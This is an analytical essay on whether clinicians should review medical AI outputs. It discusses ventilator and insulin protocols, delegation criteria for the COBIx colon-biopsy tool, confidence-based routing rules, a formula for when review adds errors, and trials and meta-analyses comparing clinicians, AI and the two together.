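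Once an AI system is accurate enough, then, almost any human reviewer will do harm. The JAMA paper argues that medicine is close to that point, citing a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and a diagnosis trial with GPT-4. But the systems described above are far from 99.9% accurate. K Health's recommendations were at least reasonable in 86% of cases, so a competent reviewer would still have many to correct.

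### The cost of waiting for a clinician

Review also takes clinicians' time, which is scarce. The shortage of primary care physicians is getting worse in virtually every country, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). If a physician has to approve every output, the number of physicians still limits how many patients AI can help. Comparing AI with a good doctor may also be of no use to a patient who can't get an appointment, because her alternative is to wait or go without care.

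Speed matters most when treatment needs frequent small changes. In a 2023 randomized trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it, according to Medical Economics.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also argue for automation on grounds of consistency in Wachter's newsletter. They cite estimates that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that 15 to 35% of older people living outside institutions are prescribed drugs that geriatricians consider inappropriate for them. Software can check every prescription against the same list, however late in the day. This argument is strong for fixed rules but weaker for generative models, whose answers can vary.

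### Objections to the evidence

The cardiologist Eric Topol, quoted by Southwick, objects that none of the essay's studies took place in real-world medicine, so its claim "remains unproven". The urgent care study did, but Topol is right about most of the others. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics, and blames the shortage on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment.

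Brodeur and colleagues have run one of the best real-world tests so far. AMIE, now running on Gemini 2.5, chatted with 100 patients up to five days before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Among the 98 who attended, AMIE's first diagnosis matched the final one in 56% of cases, and its full list included the final diagnosis in 90%. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as those of the clinic's staff, but found the staff's plans more practical and cost-effective. The staff had some advantages, since they saw the patients themselves and could read AMIE's chat and list of diagnoses first. Matching them overall is impressive, but it is a much weaker result than in the test with actors, where AMIE outperformed physicians.

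A second objection is that AI does well only when somebody else has established the facts. Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors on a "curated set of facts", but points to the UK trial in which people who used chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the trial's participants were describing somebody else's illness from a script, and that a patient who really had the worst headache of her life would say so. She may, but real patients also leave out facts whose importance they don't recognize. The urgent care study is a better reply, because its software questioned real patients itself. Wachter now expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real cases, but he still thinks Emanuel and Baker-Butler undervalue what doctors do beyond diagnosis and choosing treatment.

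Commercial interests are a third concern. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which he says he founded to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI, the maker of o3. Employees of Google, Microsoft and K Health also co-wrote the studies of their companies' systems. These interests are a reason to give less weight to results that depend on judgment, such as K Health's unblinded ratings, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

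Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who often criticizes conflicts of interest in medicine, is less troubled by them here. He says most JAMA essays are written by people who profit from what they recommend, and he would like every such essay to appear with a rebuttal from someone without a conflict. He finds it "absolutely possible" that AI will make some, perhaps many, medical decisions better than most doctors, and that doctors who override it will make outcomes worse. He says patients will still need comfort, but an oncology nurse could often provide it. He agrees only that this is possible, and sees little value in arguing over what AI might do in future when doctors could be debating what to do in clinic tomorrow.

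Others accept the evidence on diagnosis but reject the case for full automation. Adam Rodman, who worked on both the o3 study and the Boston trial, and his colleague Andrew Parsons argue that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment however accurate AI becomes (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026).

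### Why a controlled setting strengthens the case

The case for automation is much stronger when the software works from fixed inputs, can choose from only a few actions, produces results that can be measured soon, and has a safe default for uncertain cases. Insulin dosing can meet all four conditions. The inputs are blood sugar readings and the current dose, and the software can raise the dose, lower it or leave it alone. The next readings show whether the change worked. If readings are missing or dangerously low, the software can stop and alert the clinic.

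Each of these conditions removes a reason for having a clinician review every case. With fixed inputs, a reviewer who looks at the same readings has no extra information. With few possible actions, developers can test each one and limit the size of any change. If results are easy to measure, the hospital can find errors by monitoring its records instead of having a doctor check each dose in advance. Shahriar makes a related point about tasks with a definite answer, such as diagnosing celiac disease from a biopsy. With a safe default, the software doesn't have to guess in the hardest cases. Treating a patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain meets almost none of these conditions, because the relevant facts are still unknown, there are many possible actions, and delay can be fatal.

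A controlled setting makes a system easier to test and limits the damage it can do, but the system must also perform well. Many radiology tasks have fixed inputs and a short list of possible answers, but the JAMA article still makes an exception for radiology.

Unsuitable patients are also hard to screen out. Brodeur and colleagues admitted only patients with a single complaint that clinic staff had judged not to be an emergency, and excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Of the 114 patients who started a chat, two turned out partway through to meet those exclusions, because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their records. A physician was watching each of those chats, but an autonomous version would need its own rule for recognizing such a patient and a clinician ready to take over.

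## The case for a protocol that assigns each decision

A rule for spotting unsuitable patients, together with a clinician who takes over their care, is already a small protocol. The third position is that every clinical AI system should run under one. Someone who holds this view can agree with Ezekiel Emanuel that reviewing every output wastes time and can add errors, and with the AMA that some decisions need a physician. A hospital still has to specify which decisions need one, but once it has written them down, it can test its choices on real cases.

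Two groups have done much of the research behind this position. Since the 1980s, Alan Morris, an intensive care physician in Salt Lake City, and his colleagues have built computer protocols that give staff exact instructions for treating a patient, and have recorded how often staff follow them. More recently, a team of computer scientists and pathologists in England proposed rules for whether the clinician or the AI should make a decision.

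### From patient data to a single instruction

Morris's ventilator protocol began as a research tool. His group was testing a machine that supports patients with failing lungs by treating their blood outside the body. If doctors had set the ventilators differently for patients with and without the machine, the group couldn't have told whether the machine or the ventilator settings affected the results. The group therefore wrote explicit if–then rules for the ventilator and ran them on the hospital's computer. Morris and colleagues later called such protocols "eActions", which they propose only for treatments with credible evidence about patient outcomes.

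The group's insulin protocol shows how much detail this takes. Severe illness often raises blood sugar, and intensive care nurses treat this with an insulin drip, but too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low. A guideline might include the advice not to lower blood sugar too rapidly. Before Morris's group could program that advice, clinicians had to agree on a number for "too rapidly". The finished program uses the latest readings and the current drip rate to calculate a new rate and a time for the next measurement.

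Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 178 milligrams per decilitre, up from 138 two hours ago, and the nurse raises the drip by one unit an hour. The protocol must specify whether she measures again after one hour or two. No trial had compared the two intervals when Morris's group wrote its rules, but the group had to choose one in advance for every nurse. It aimed for a reasonable rule, without claiming it was the best, and revised it as results came in. When doctors at other hospitals worried about low blood sugar, the group cut the wait from two hours to one for any reading below the target range.

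*Computer clinical decision support that automates personalized clinical care* (Morris, Horvat and colleagues, 2022) argues that gaps like this will never close completely, because trials are too expensive and slow to answer every question that comes up in care. Current guidelines cover only a small fraction of what clinicians do, and staff in underserved areas often lack the training to follow the more advanced guidelines.

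### Why staff could decline, and how often they did

The Salt Lake City protocols ran in open loop, so a nurse or respiratory therapist accepted or declined each instruction. The developers knew they couldn't anticipate everything that happens at a bedside. Staff who declined an insulin instruction picked a reason from a menu or typed one in, and the group used those reasons to improve the rules. Jouvet and colleagues also want developers to record and study refusals, and they note that the commercial ventilator programs of 2011 couldn't do this.

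Staff rarely refused the protocols' instructions. In a small study whose abstract appears on Neonatology on the Web, a computerized protocol for weaning patients off the ventilator managed nine critically ill patients for 1,075 hours, and staff followed 1,321 of its 1,394 instructions (94.8%). Staff accepted the insulin protocol's instructions at similar rates, about 94% in Salt Lake City and 92 to 98% when other hospitals tried it.

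Ordinary guidelines do much worse. Morris estimates that even advanced health systems deliver the care with the best evidence only about half the time (abstract, *2023 MCBK global meeting*, 2024). Under a protocol called Wake Up and Breathe, for example, a nurse stops the patient's sedation each day to see whether he can tolerate being awake, and then a respiratory therapist withdraws the ventilator's support to see whether he can breathe without it. In trials, this shortened the time patients spent on the ventilator and reduced deaths. Yet often fewer than half of eligible patients get the two tests, according to *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* (Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues, 2024).

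Yildirim and her co-authors spent more than 40 hours watching staff in three intensive care units and interviewed 17 of them. Few objected to the protocol, but staff were unsure which patients were eligible, when the therapist would arrive, whether the physician wanted the test, and even what counted as a sedative. So they turned to tasks they were sure about and missed the time before morning rounds, which often kept the patient on the ventilator for another day. This finding supports the third position more directly than Morris's compliance figures do, because much of the uncertainty was about who should act.

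The two sets of figures measure slightly different things. One is the share of computer-displayed instructions that staff followed, and the other is the share of eligible patients who got the right care. High compliance also doesn't mean that the instructions were right, since staff with automation bias would follow wrong ones just as often.

Staff in the weaning study refused 42 of the computer's instructions, and 23 of those were to remove the breathing tube. If a patient can't breathe without the tube, staff have to put it back, which carries its own risks, whereas they can undo a small change in pressure within minutes. Staff were willing to let the computer make routine adjustments but were more inclined to make the riskiest decision themselves. SmartCare/PS, the commercial weaning program, leaves that decision to staff.

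### Did patients do better?

There is some evidence that these protocols helped patients. In a multicenter randomized trial, patients whose staff used the Salt Lake City ventilator protocol came off the ventilator sooner and had less trouble with low blood oxygen than patients who got usual care. *Ventilator Weaning* (Akhtar, 2006) describes another multicenter trial, in which a closed-loop program from different developers shortened both time on the ventilator and time in intensive care compared with physician-directed weaning. In a trial with 30 children that Jouvet and colleagues cite, SmartCare/PS also sped up weaning without changing how often weaning failed.

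The record of the insulin protocol is harder to interpret. Severe low blood sugar occurred in 0.08% of measurements in Salt Lake City and in 0.3% when other hospitals used the program, below the 0.5% limit that Morris's group had set beforehand. But the original target of 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre came from a report that tight control saved lives. In 2009, the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial found that patients whose doctors aimed for almost the same range died more often than those whose doctors allowed readings of up to 180. Morris's group then let users change the target. Nurses who had followed the program faithfully had probably been using the wrong target. Sumant Ranji's warning that better processes do not necessarily lead to better outcomes applies to protocols too.

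### Three routes for a case

Morris's rules specify what to do, though the clinician can refuse. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for who makes each decision. Its delegation criteria assign each case to one of three routes. In "AI only" cases, the AI's output is the final decision. In "clinician only" cases, the AI makes no prediction. In "clinician and AI together" cases, the clinician sees the AI's prediction and the reasons for it, and then decides.

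Advocates of assigning each decision by protocol oppose showing clinicians the AI's output in every case, because it gives busy people the extra job of checking it and because a prediction on the screen can anchor a clinician to the wrong diagnosis. Their own proposal still carries the risk of anchoring in the cases that clinician and AI handle together, which include the most serious ones. They suggest limiting that risk by showing only some predictions, such as confident findings of disease, as a prompt to look again.

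The criteria use six factors, starting with the type of task because it can rule out delegation altogether. Jia and colleagues consider reading scans and tissue slides suitable, since the answer depends less on the rest of the patient's situation. They consider intensive care less suitable, because patients there vary widely and need adjustments in real time. Morris's experience suggests that "intensive care" is too broad a category, since it includes tasks such as adjusting an insulin drip, which involves a few numbers, small steps and another reading within two hours.

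If the task is suitable, developers and clinicians specify exactly what the AI may receive as input, which answers it can give and which patients it covers. They then consider the other five factors together, going back to each as often as necessary:

- Clinical context is the patient's history, symptoms, other test results and treatment so far. If the AI can't take some of this into account, the routing rules should.
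- Criticality is how much depends on a particular output. One colon biopsy may show a trivial change and the next may show cancer, so the same task can need different routes.
- The AI's confidence score is useful if a validation study shows that it tracks how often the AI is right.
- Failure modes of the AI are the cases it tends to get wrong even though they are within its scope. A prostate cancer tool, for example, struggled with several unusual forms of the disease.
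- Failure modes of humans are the cases in which clinicians need help. Pathologists who read colon biopsies most often go wrong over the type of a serrated polyp, one with a saw-toothed structure, and over how abnormal the cells in a polyp are.

### A biopsy's path through COBIx

Jia and colleagues work through these factors for COBIx, an AI tool that reads slides of colon and rectum tissue taken during an endoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. These biopsies make up about a tenth of all tissue samples that laboratories receive, and roughly 30 to 40% of them are normal, so a tool that could report even some of the normal ones would save pathologists a lot of reading.

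Suppose a laboratory receives a colon sample from a 60-year-old woman's endoscopy and prepares a slide with the standard pink and purple stain. COBIx covers only slides from adults with that stain, so hers qualifies. If she had ever had a transplant, the slide would go to a pathologist, because she might have graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's own tissue. The disease is too rare for COBIx to have learned to recognize it.

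A quality check comes next. It sends slides to a pathologist if they are out of focus or folded, or if the sample has too little colon tissue or contains tissue from the neighboring small bowel or anus. This is a simple form of hand-back that happens before the AI has given any answer.

The software then outlines the structures on the slide, such as glands and cell nuclei, and measures features that pathologists use to recognize disease. A neural network uses these features to classify the biopsy as normal or as one of four abnormal types: urgent growths, non-urgent growths, other urgent diseases, and other non-urgent diseases. The cut-offs are deliberately strict, so even a small area of cancer, or of the severe cell changes that can precede it, makes the whole slide abnormal, and a pathologist must see it.

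Next, if the network is confident that the slide is abnormal, a pathologist reviews it with the AI's help, and the urgent categories go to the front of the queue. If the network isn't confident either way, a pathologist reads the slide and can ask for the AI's prediction.

If COBIx is confident that the slide is normal, the next step depends on the endoscopy report. If the endoscopist also saw nothing wrong, the laboratory can issue an automated report that no pathologist has read. If the endoscopist saw something abnormal, COBIx may be mistaken, so the slide goes to a pathologist. A slide can also go to a pathologist because of clinical suspicion. For example, if COBIx turned out to be poor at detecting spirochetosis, a bacterial infection that barely changes the tissue, a doctor who suspected it could have a pathologist read the slide.

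The woman's biopsy therefore skips the pathologist only if it passes all of these checks, which is a much stricter test than a high score alone. The full workflow is still a plan, since Jia and colleagues give no results for it. Of the three co-authors who contributed the COBIx example, Simon Graham and David Snead are co-founders and shareholders of the company Histofy, and the third does occasional work for it.

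Jia and colleagues leave one of the six factors, human failure modes, out of the COBIx example because the cases that pathologists find hard are varied and poorly defined, and COBIx may also perform poorly on them. If it does, combining COBIx with pathologists will remove fewer errors than the argument from complementary strengths implies.

### Simpler routing rules

Jia and colleagues discuss three rules, proposed by other researchers, that need little more than the AI's prediction and its confidence. CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow), from Dvijotham and colleagues, accepts the AI's answer when the AI is confident and otherwise leaves the decision entirely to a clinician. Smith and colleagues, working with chest X-rays, automate only the results that the AI confidently calls normal and send all other patients through the hospital's usual process. Leibig and colleagues'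 "decision referral", for mammograms, also lets the AI report the scans it confidently calls normal. A radiologist reads the rest without seeing the AI's prediction, but a warning appears if she passes over a lesion that the AI is confident about.

| Rule | AI confident the case is normal | AI confident it is abnormal | AI not confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | AI alone | AI alone | Clinician alone |
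| Confident normals only | AI alone | Usual care | Usual care |
| Decision referral | AI alone | Radiologist, with a warning if she misses the lesion | Radiologist alone |
| COBIx proposal | AI alone if the endoscopy was normal, otherwise a pathologist | Pathologist with AI | Pathologist, who can ask for the AI's prediction |

The rules differ most over confident findings of disease. Under CoDoC, the AI could diagnose a cancer with no clinician involved. Jia and colleagues object that some decisions are too important for that, however confident the AI is. Automating only the normal cases avoids this problem but wastes the AI's ability to spot lesions that people miss.

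Decision referral makes use of that ability without letting the AI influence the radiologist's first impression, because she forms it before seeing the AI's prediction. A warning appears only when she and the AI disagree about a possible cancer. In Leibig and colleagues' study, the approach improved sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with unaided radiologists. A gain in both is unusual, because a reader who flags more cancers normally flags more healthy women too. But the study was retrospective, so it could show which cancers a warning would have pointed out, but not whether a busy radiologist would have changed her mind.

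Jia and colleagues also object that none of the three rules takes clinical context into account. This is a strong point for the colon, where the endoscopy report is already available at no extra cost. But a simple rule is easier to test. A hospital can check a rule with one threshold on a few thousand past cases, whereas each extra condition in the COBIx workflow creates another, smaller group of patients to check separately. Extra conditions that only send cases to a pathologist, as those in the COBIx example do, at least fail safely.

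### What a looser threshold costs

All four rules need a threshold for "confident". A laboratory could choose the wrong one, as in this example with invented numbers. The laboratory runs software like COBIx on 1,000 past biopsies whose diagnoses it knows, 350 of them normal. With a strict threshold, the AI would sign out 250 biopsies as normal, including one that was abnormal. With a looser threshold, it would sign out 320, including five that were abnormal.

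Loosening the threshold lets the AI sign out 70 more biopsies, an increase of 28%, but it also adds four misses, or about one in every 18 of the extra cases. A laboratory that would never buy software with that error rate would be accepting it for those 70 patients. The share of correct sign-outs falls only from 99.6% to 98.4% because it averages the 70 doubtful slides with the 250 easy ones that also passed the strict threshold.

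A pathologist would miss some abnormalities too. If she would have caught three of the four, the looser threshold results in three extra misses per 1,000 biopsies and saves the time it takes to read 70 slides. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is missed, because a delayed diagnosis is more dangerous for cancer than for mild inflammation.

Clinical context can make the trade-off much better. Say the endoscopy was abnormal in 20 of the 70 patients, including three of the four with missed abnormalities. If those 20 slides go to a pathologist, the AI signs out the other 50 with one miss. This works less well for diseases the camera can't show. Microscopic colitis, a cause of chronic diarrhea, usually looks normal during an endoscopy, so a normal result doesn't rule it out and doctors take a biopsy to check.

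The strict threshold may also be less safe than it looks. With one miss in 250, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 2.2%, or one in 45. The laboratory would need thousands of past cases to be sure that the true miss rate is close to one in 250.

Automation also reduces pathologists' work by less than it reduces their number of cases. Jia and colleagues warn that the cases an AI can sign out are probably the ones clinicians already handle fastest. If a pathologist needs two minutes for each of the 250 easy slides and eight for each of the others, automation removes a quarter of her slides but less than 8% of her reading time. Fewer of the remaining slides would be normal, about 13% compared with 35% of all biopsies in the invented laboratory. Jia and colleagues worry that trainees, who traditionally start with simple cases, will see too few to learn what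 normal looks like, and that pathologists who rarely see a healthy colon may start to overdiagnose disease.

### When the score is wrong

Routing cases by confidence fails when the AI is confident and wrong. Developers can calibrate a score so that the AI is correct on about 90% of the slides it scores at 0.9, but Jia and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks tend to be overconfident and that researchers don't agree on the best way to calculate confidence. Correct predictions still generally score higher than mistakes and unfamiliar inputs, so the score is more reliable for ranking cases than as a literal probability.

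Even a perfectly calibrated score describes an average. Suppose COBIx gives 1,000 slides a 0.99 chance of being normal and is right about 990 of them. The ten errors could still all be cases of the same rare disease, which the software misses every time. Nobody could tell this from the scores without sorting the errors by diagnosis, and Jia and colleagues accordingly want developers to report errors in clinically relevant terms as well as counting false negatives.

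A disease missing from the training data is a worse problem. COBIx must assign each slide to one of five categories, none of which is "unfamiliar". It might give a slide with graft-versus-host disease a low score, which would send it to a pathologist, or it might classify the slide as normal with high confidence. The rule about transplants protects the patient in either case, but it exists only because somebody anticipated the disease.

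### Patients the rules don't foresee

The rule also works only if the doctor who orders the biopsy mentions the transplant. If the doctor forgets, a patient with graft-versus-host disease and a normal endoscopy could get an automated, normal biopsy report.

Jouvet and colleagues doubt that any one protocol can fit all situations, because patients differ too much and their condition keeps changing. The results for the first 20 children on SmartCare/PS support this. The program is designed to keep a child's breathing within a comfortable range, and the median child spent 91% of the time there, but individual figures ranged from 0.7% to 99%. It also excludes children who weigh less than 15 kilograms, so a unit that treats babies needs a second protocol.

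The usual solution is to send any case the rules don't cover to a clinician. That works for the 12-kilogram child, because weighing her shows that she is outside the limits, but not for the patient whose transplant nobody mentioned, because he looks like an ordinary case under every rule on the list.

Under Morris's protocols, a nurse who saw that an instruction made no sense for such a patient could decline it, and her reason helped the developers fix the rule. When the AI signs out a biopsy alone, nobody can decline, so the laboratory has to look for mistakes, which is slow. If the AI misses one abnormality in every 250 sign-outs and a pathologist rereads a random 5% of them, she can expect to find one miss for every 5,000 sign-outs. By then the AI will have missed about 20. Rereading more of the slides that only just cleared the threshold would find errors faster, but not those made with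 high confidence. A laboratory could also start with pathologists reading every biopsy and withdraw them in stages, as Utah is doing with AI prescriptions.

Patients the rules didn't anticipate are a serious problem for the "AI only" route, but they don't make written rules worse than no rules. A pathologist can also overlook a rare disease, and her colleagues may not learn from her mistake. A laboratory that adds the disease to its delegation criteria protects every later patient, at least until the software changes.

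### When the software changes

A threshold applies only to the software version it was set for. Suppose the laboratory's vendor releases an update that is more accurate overall but tends to give higher scores. If the laboratory keeps the old threshold, more slides will exceed it, including some doubtful ones that used to go to a pathologist. More patients with an abnormality could then get an automated report of a normal result, even though the software has improved.

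Jia and colleagues therefore say that any update to the AI should prompt a review of the delegation criteria. Morris's group checked its updates by keeping a file of patient data with the instructions the validated protocol gave for them, and rerunning the file after every change to the rules. Any instruction that differed had to be one the group meant to change. This check is fairly easy with if–then rules, because changing one rule leaves most instructions unchanged. But retraining a neural network can shift every score a little, and the laboratory then has to recount the sign-outs and misses in its past biopsies and choose a new threshold.

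That takes work from both the vendor, which knows what it changed, and the hospital, which has the slides and the diagnoses. Jia and colleagues expect the two to develop the criteria together, and they want regulation flexible enough to allow it. They point to the FDA's draft guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes in advance which changes it may make to a device and how it will assess them. Such a plan covers the vendor's changes. If the laboratory buys a new slide scanner or switches stain brands, the scores may also shift, and its own staff will have to remember to rerun the test.

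## Does clinician review make AI decisions more accurate?

How much review helps or harms depends on the same three quantities as before: the AI's error rate *e*, the share *c* of its errors that a clinician corrects, and the share *f* of its correct outputs that she spoils. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The part before the plus sign is the errors the clinician missed, and the part after it is the errors she introduced.

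Suppose a clinician corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 5% of its correct outputs. An AI that is wrong 10% of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. She corrects 50 and adds 45, so the error rate falls slightly, to 9.5%. An AI that is wrong 2% of the time makes only 20 errors. She corrects 10 and adds 49, so the error rate rises to 5.9%, almost three times the AI's own rate. Her review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), where *c* is the share of errors she corrects and *f* is the share of correct outputs she spoils. In this example, that threshold is about 9%.

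If the reviewer wrongly changed half as many correct outputs, her break-even point would fall to just under 5%. Catching all of the AI's errors would lower it by the same amount. Leaving correct outputs alone is very important when the AI is accurate, because there are so many of them.

Both shares change as the software improves. A better model may make only errors that are hard to spot, which lowers *c*, and a clinician who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them.

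### When some errors are worse than others

The formula counts every error equally. With the AI that is wrong 2% of the time, the clinician removes 10 errors and adds 49. If the 10 are missed heart attacks and the 49 are unnecessary blood tests, her review is well worth having, even though it almost triples the number of errors.

To allow for this, let *w* be how many times worse, on average, the errors the clinician corrects are than the ones she introduces. Review reduces total harm if *w* × *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. In this example, *w* has to be at least 4.9. If the AI were wrong only 0.1% of the time, *w* would have to be about 100, so even a reviewer who prevents grave errors can do more harm than good if those errors are rare enough. *w* can also be less than 1, if the errors she introduces are worse on average, such as sending home patients whom the AI had correctly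 marked as emergencies.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) accept that people may be worth keeping in the loop if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when AI is more accurate on average. They suggest scoring these systems by how likely each kind of error is and how much harm it would do. Most experiments on clinician review instead measure only accuracy, so two clinicians who each correct half of an AI's errors get the same score even if one catches all the dangerous errors and the other catches only trivial ones.

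### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, which the JAMA essay cites, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

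A hospital deciding whether to add a reviewer to an AI system it already has needs to compare the AI alone with the AI and a person together. On average, adding a person raised the score by 0.30, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average effect could be zero. The effect differed depending on whether the AI or the person was better alone. In the 249 of 370 comparisons where the AI was better, adding the person lowered its score by about 0.5. In the other 121, where the person was better, the combination outscored both, beating the person by 0.46.

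Using the same experimental setup, one research team found that people and AI together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, review is most useful where clinicians are still better than the AI, and it starts to reduce accuracy at about the point where a hospital begins to consider automation.

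The evidence from Vaccaro and colleagues supports only tentative conclusions about doctors, because they give no separate results for medicine. They cite three studies of doctors as examples, but 164 of the 370 comparisons used crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. A crowdworker guessing about hotel reviews has far less basis for correctly overruling an AI than a radiologist does. The experiments also predate nearly all research on how people work with generative AI.

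*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, addresses the last problem. It describes a meta-analysis of generative AI in which AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October the meta-analysis covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. Only 171 of the comparisons included AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. That gap shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The experiments also come from many fields, including education, programming and creative work.

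Both analyses offer some support for using a protocol to divide the work. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person or the AI in advance. In one, the AI estimated its own and a person's chance of classifying each image correctly, then kept the images where its chance was higher and passed the rest to a person. This system was right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. But three experiments are too few to establish anything, and their average gain was not statistically significant. In the larger 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the labor did significantly better than those that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association, since experiments that divide the labor may differ in other ways.

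### Trials with clinicians alone, AI alone and both

The medical trials that tested all three arrangements are small, but they involve real clinicians. The best known is the GPT-4 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), which the JAMA essay also cites. Physicians diagnosed written cases using either the usual references alone or those references plus GPT-4. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that trial, access to the model raised scores by just 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8), while the model alone outscored both groups of physicians by 16 points.

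That result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old and about a third of the physicians had never used generative AI before. The researchers suggested that the physicians didn't know how to prompt the model well.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better way for physicians and AI to work together would help. The trial used the same cases and scoring scheme with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a colleague. The AI analyzed each case, listed where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticized both. One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first and could then revise their answers.

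Physicians averaged 75% without AI, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different statistically from either combination, but the trial was too small to rule out modest differences. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the 2024 trial to how they set up the collaboration. That may be right, since the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. But only 8% of their physicians were new to generative AI, so experience with it could explain some of the improvement.

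When the AI gave a second opinion, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. These counts measure how the AI changed physicians' answers, but estimating *c* and *f* requires knowing how often physicians improved or worsened the AI's answers, which few trials report.

Bentegeac and colleagues gave 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, up to ten complex kidney cases each, with text and images. Doctors could list three diagnoses per case. The list included the right one in 37.2% of cases for doctors without AI and 57.5% for doctors who answered, saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and then answered again. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

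In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of those answers and left the other 93 wrong. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion, so the suggestions helped the doctors far more often than they hurt. But if GPT-5 had been making the decisions and the doctors had been reviewing them, those 93 responses would count as correct outputs that the review made wrong. A reviewer who is neither misled nor careless can still make an AI less accurate by preferring her own answer when it is wrong.

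GPT-5 beat the doctors it helped by almost 20 points, the largest lead in these trials, but this probably overstates the lead it would have in a clinic. The cases were tidy, and each had a single right diagnosis. The doctors were also unpaid, and those in the AI group correctly diagnosed only 25.4% of cases before they saw the AI's suggestion, a lower share than the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming.

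Results from radiology are similar to those from written cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Its help was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, and it did harm when the AI's confidence was low. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This is close to the CoDoC rule, except that clinicians see the AI's advice in some cases.

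There are too few of these medical trials for a meta-analysis to settle the matter. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed ones that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Only two reported diagnostic accuracy in a form that could be combined. On average, clinicians with the model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes both a large drop in accuracy and a gain bigger than is possible in practice.

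Two other studies, when pooled, showed a gain of about 5 percentage points in diagnosis and management scores. The gain was statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that compared all three arrangements, clinicians with AI did not always beat AI alone. The meta-analysis doesn't yet seem to favor either side.

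### Who should answer first

Clinicians can see the AI's answer along with the case, or they can commit to their own answer first. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared these arrangements in four studies with practicing clinicians and recorded cases:

- 14 radiologists classified 240 MRI scans of the knee as normal or abnormal.
- 44 medical professionals classified 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity.
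- 16 orthopedists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine.
- 256 specialists and trainees diagnosed up to 90 short videos from inside the bowel.

The table shows the share of correct answers. The spine and bowel studies did not test showing the AI's answer along with the case.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician answers first, then sees the AI's answer | Clinician sees the AI's answer with the case | Second clinician settles disagreements (simulated) |
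|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 87% |
| ECG | 54% | 70% | 66% | 82% | 63% |
| Spine X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | – | 89% |
| Bowel video | 77% | 82% | 80% | – | 85% |

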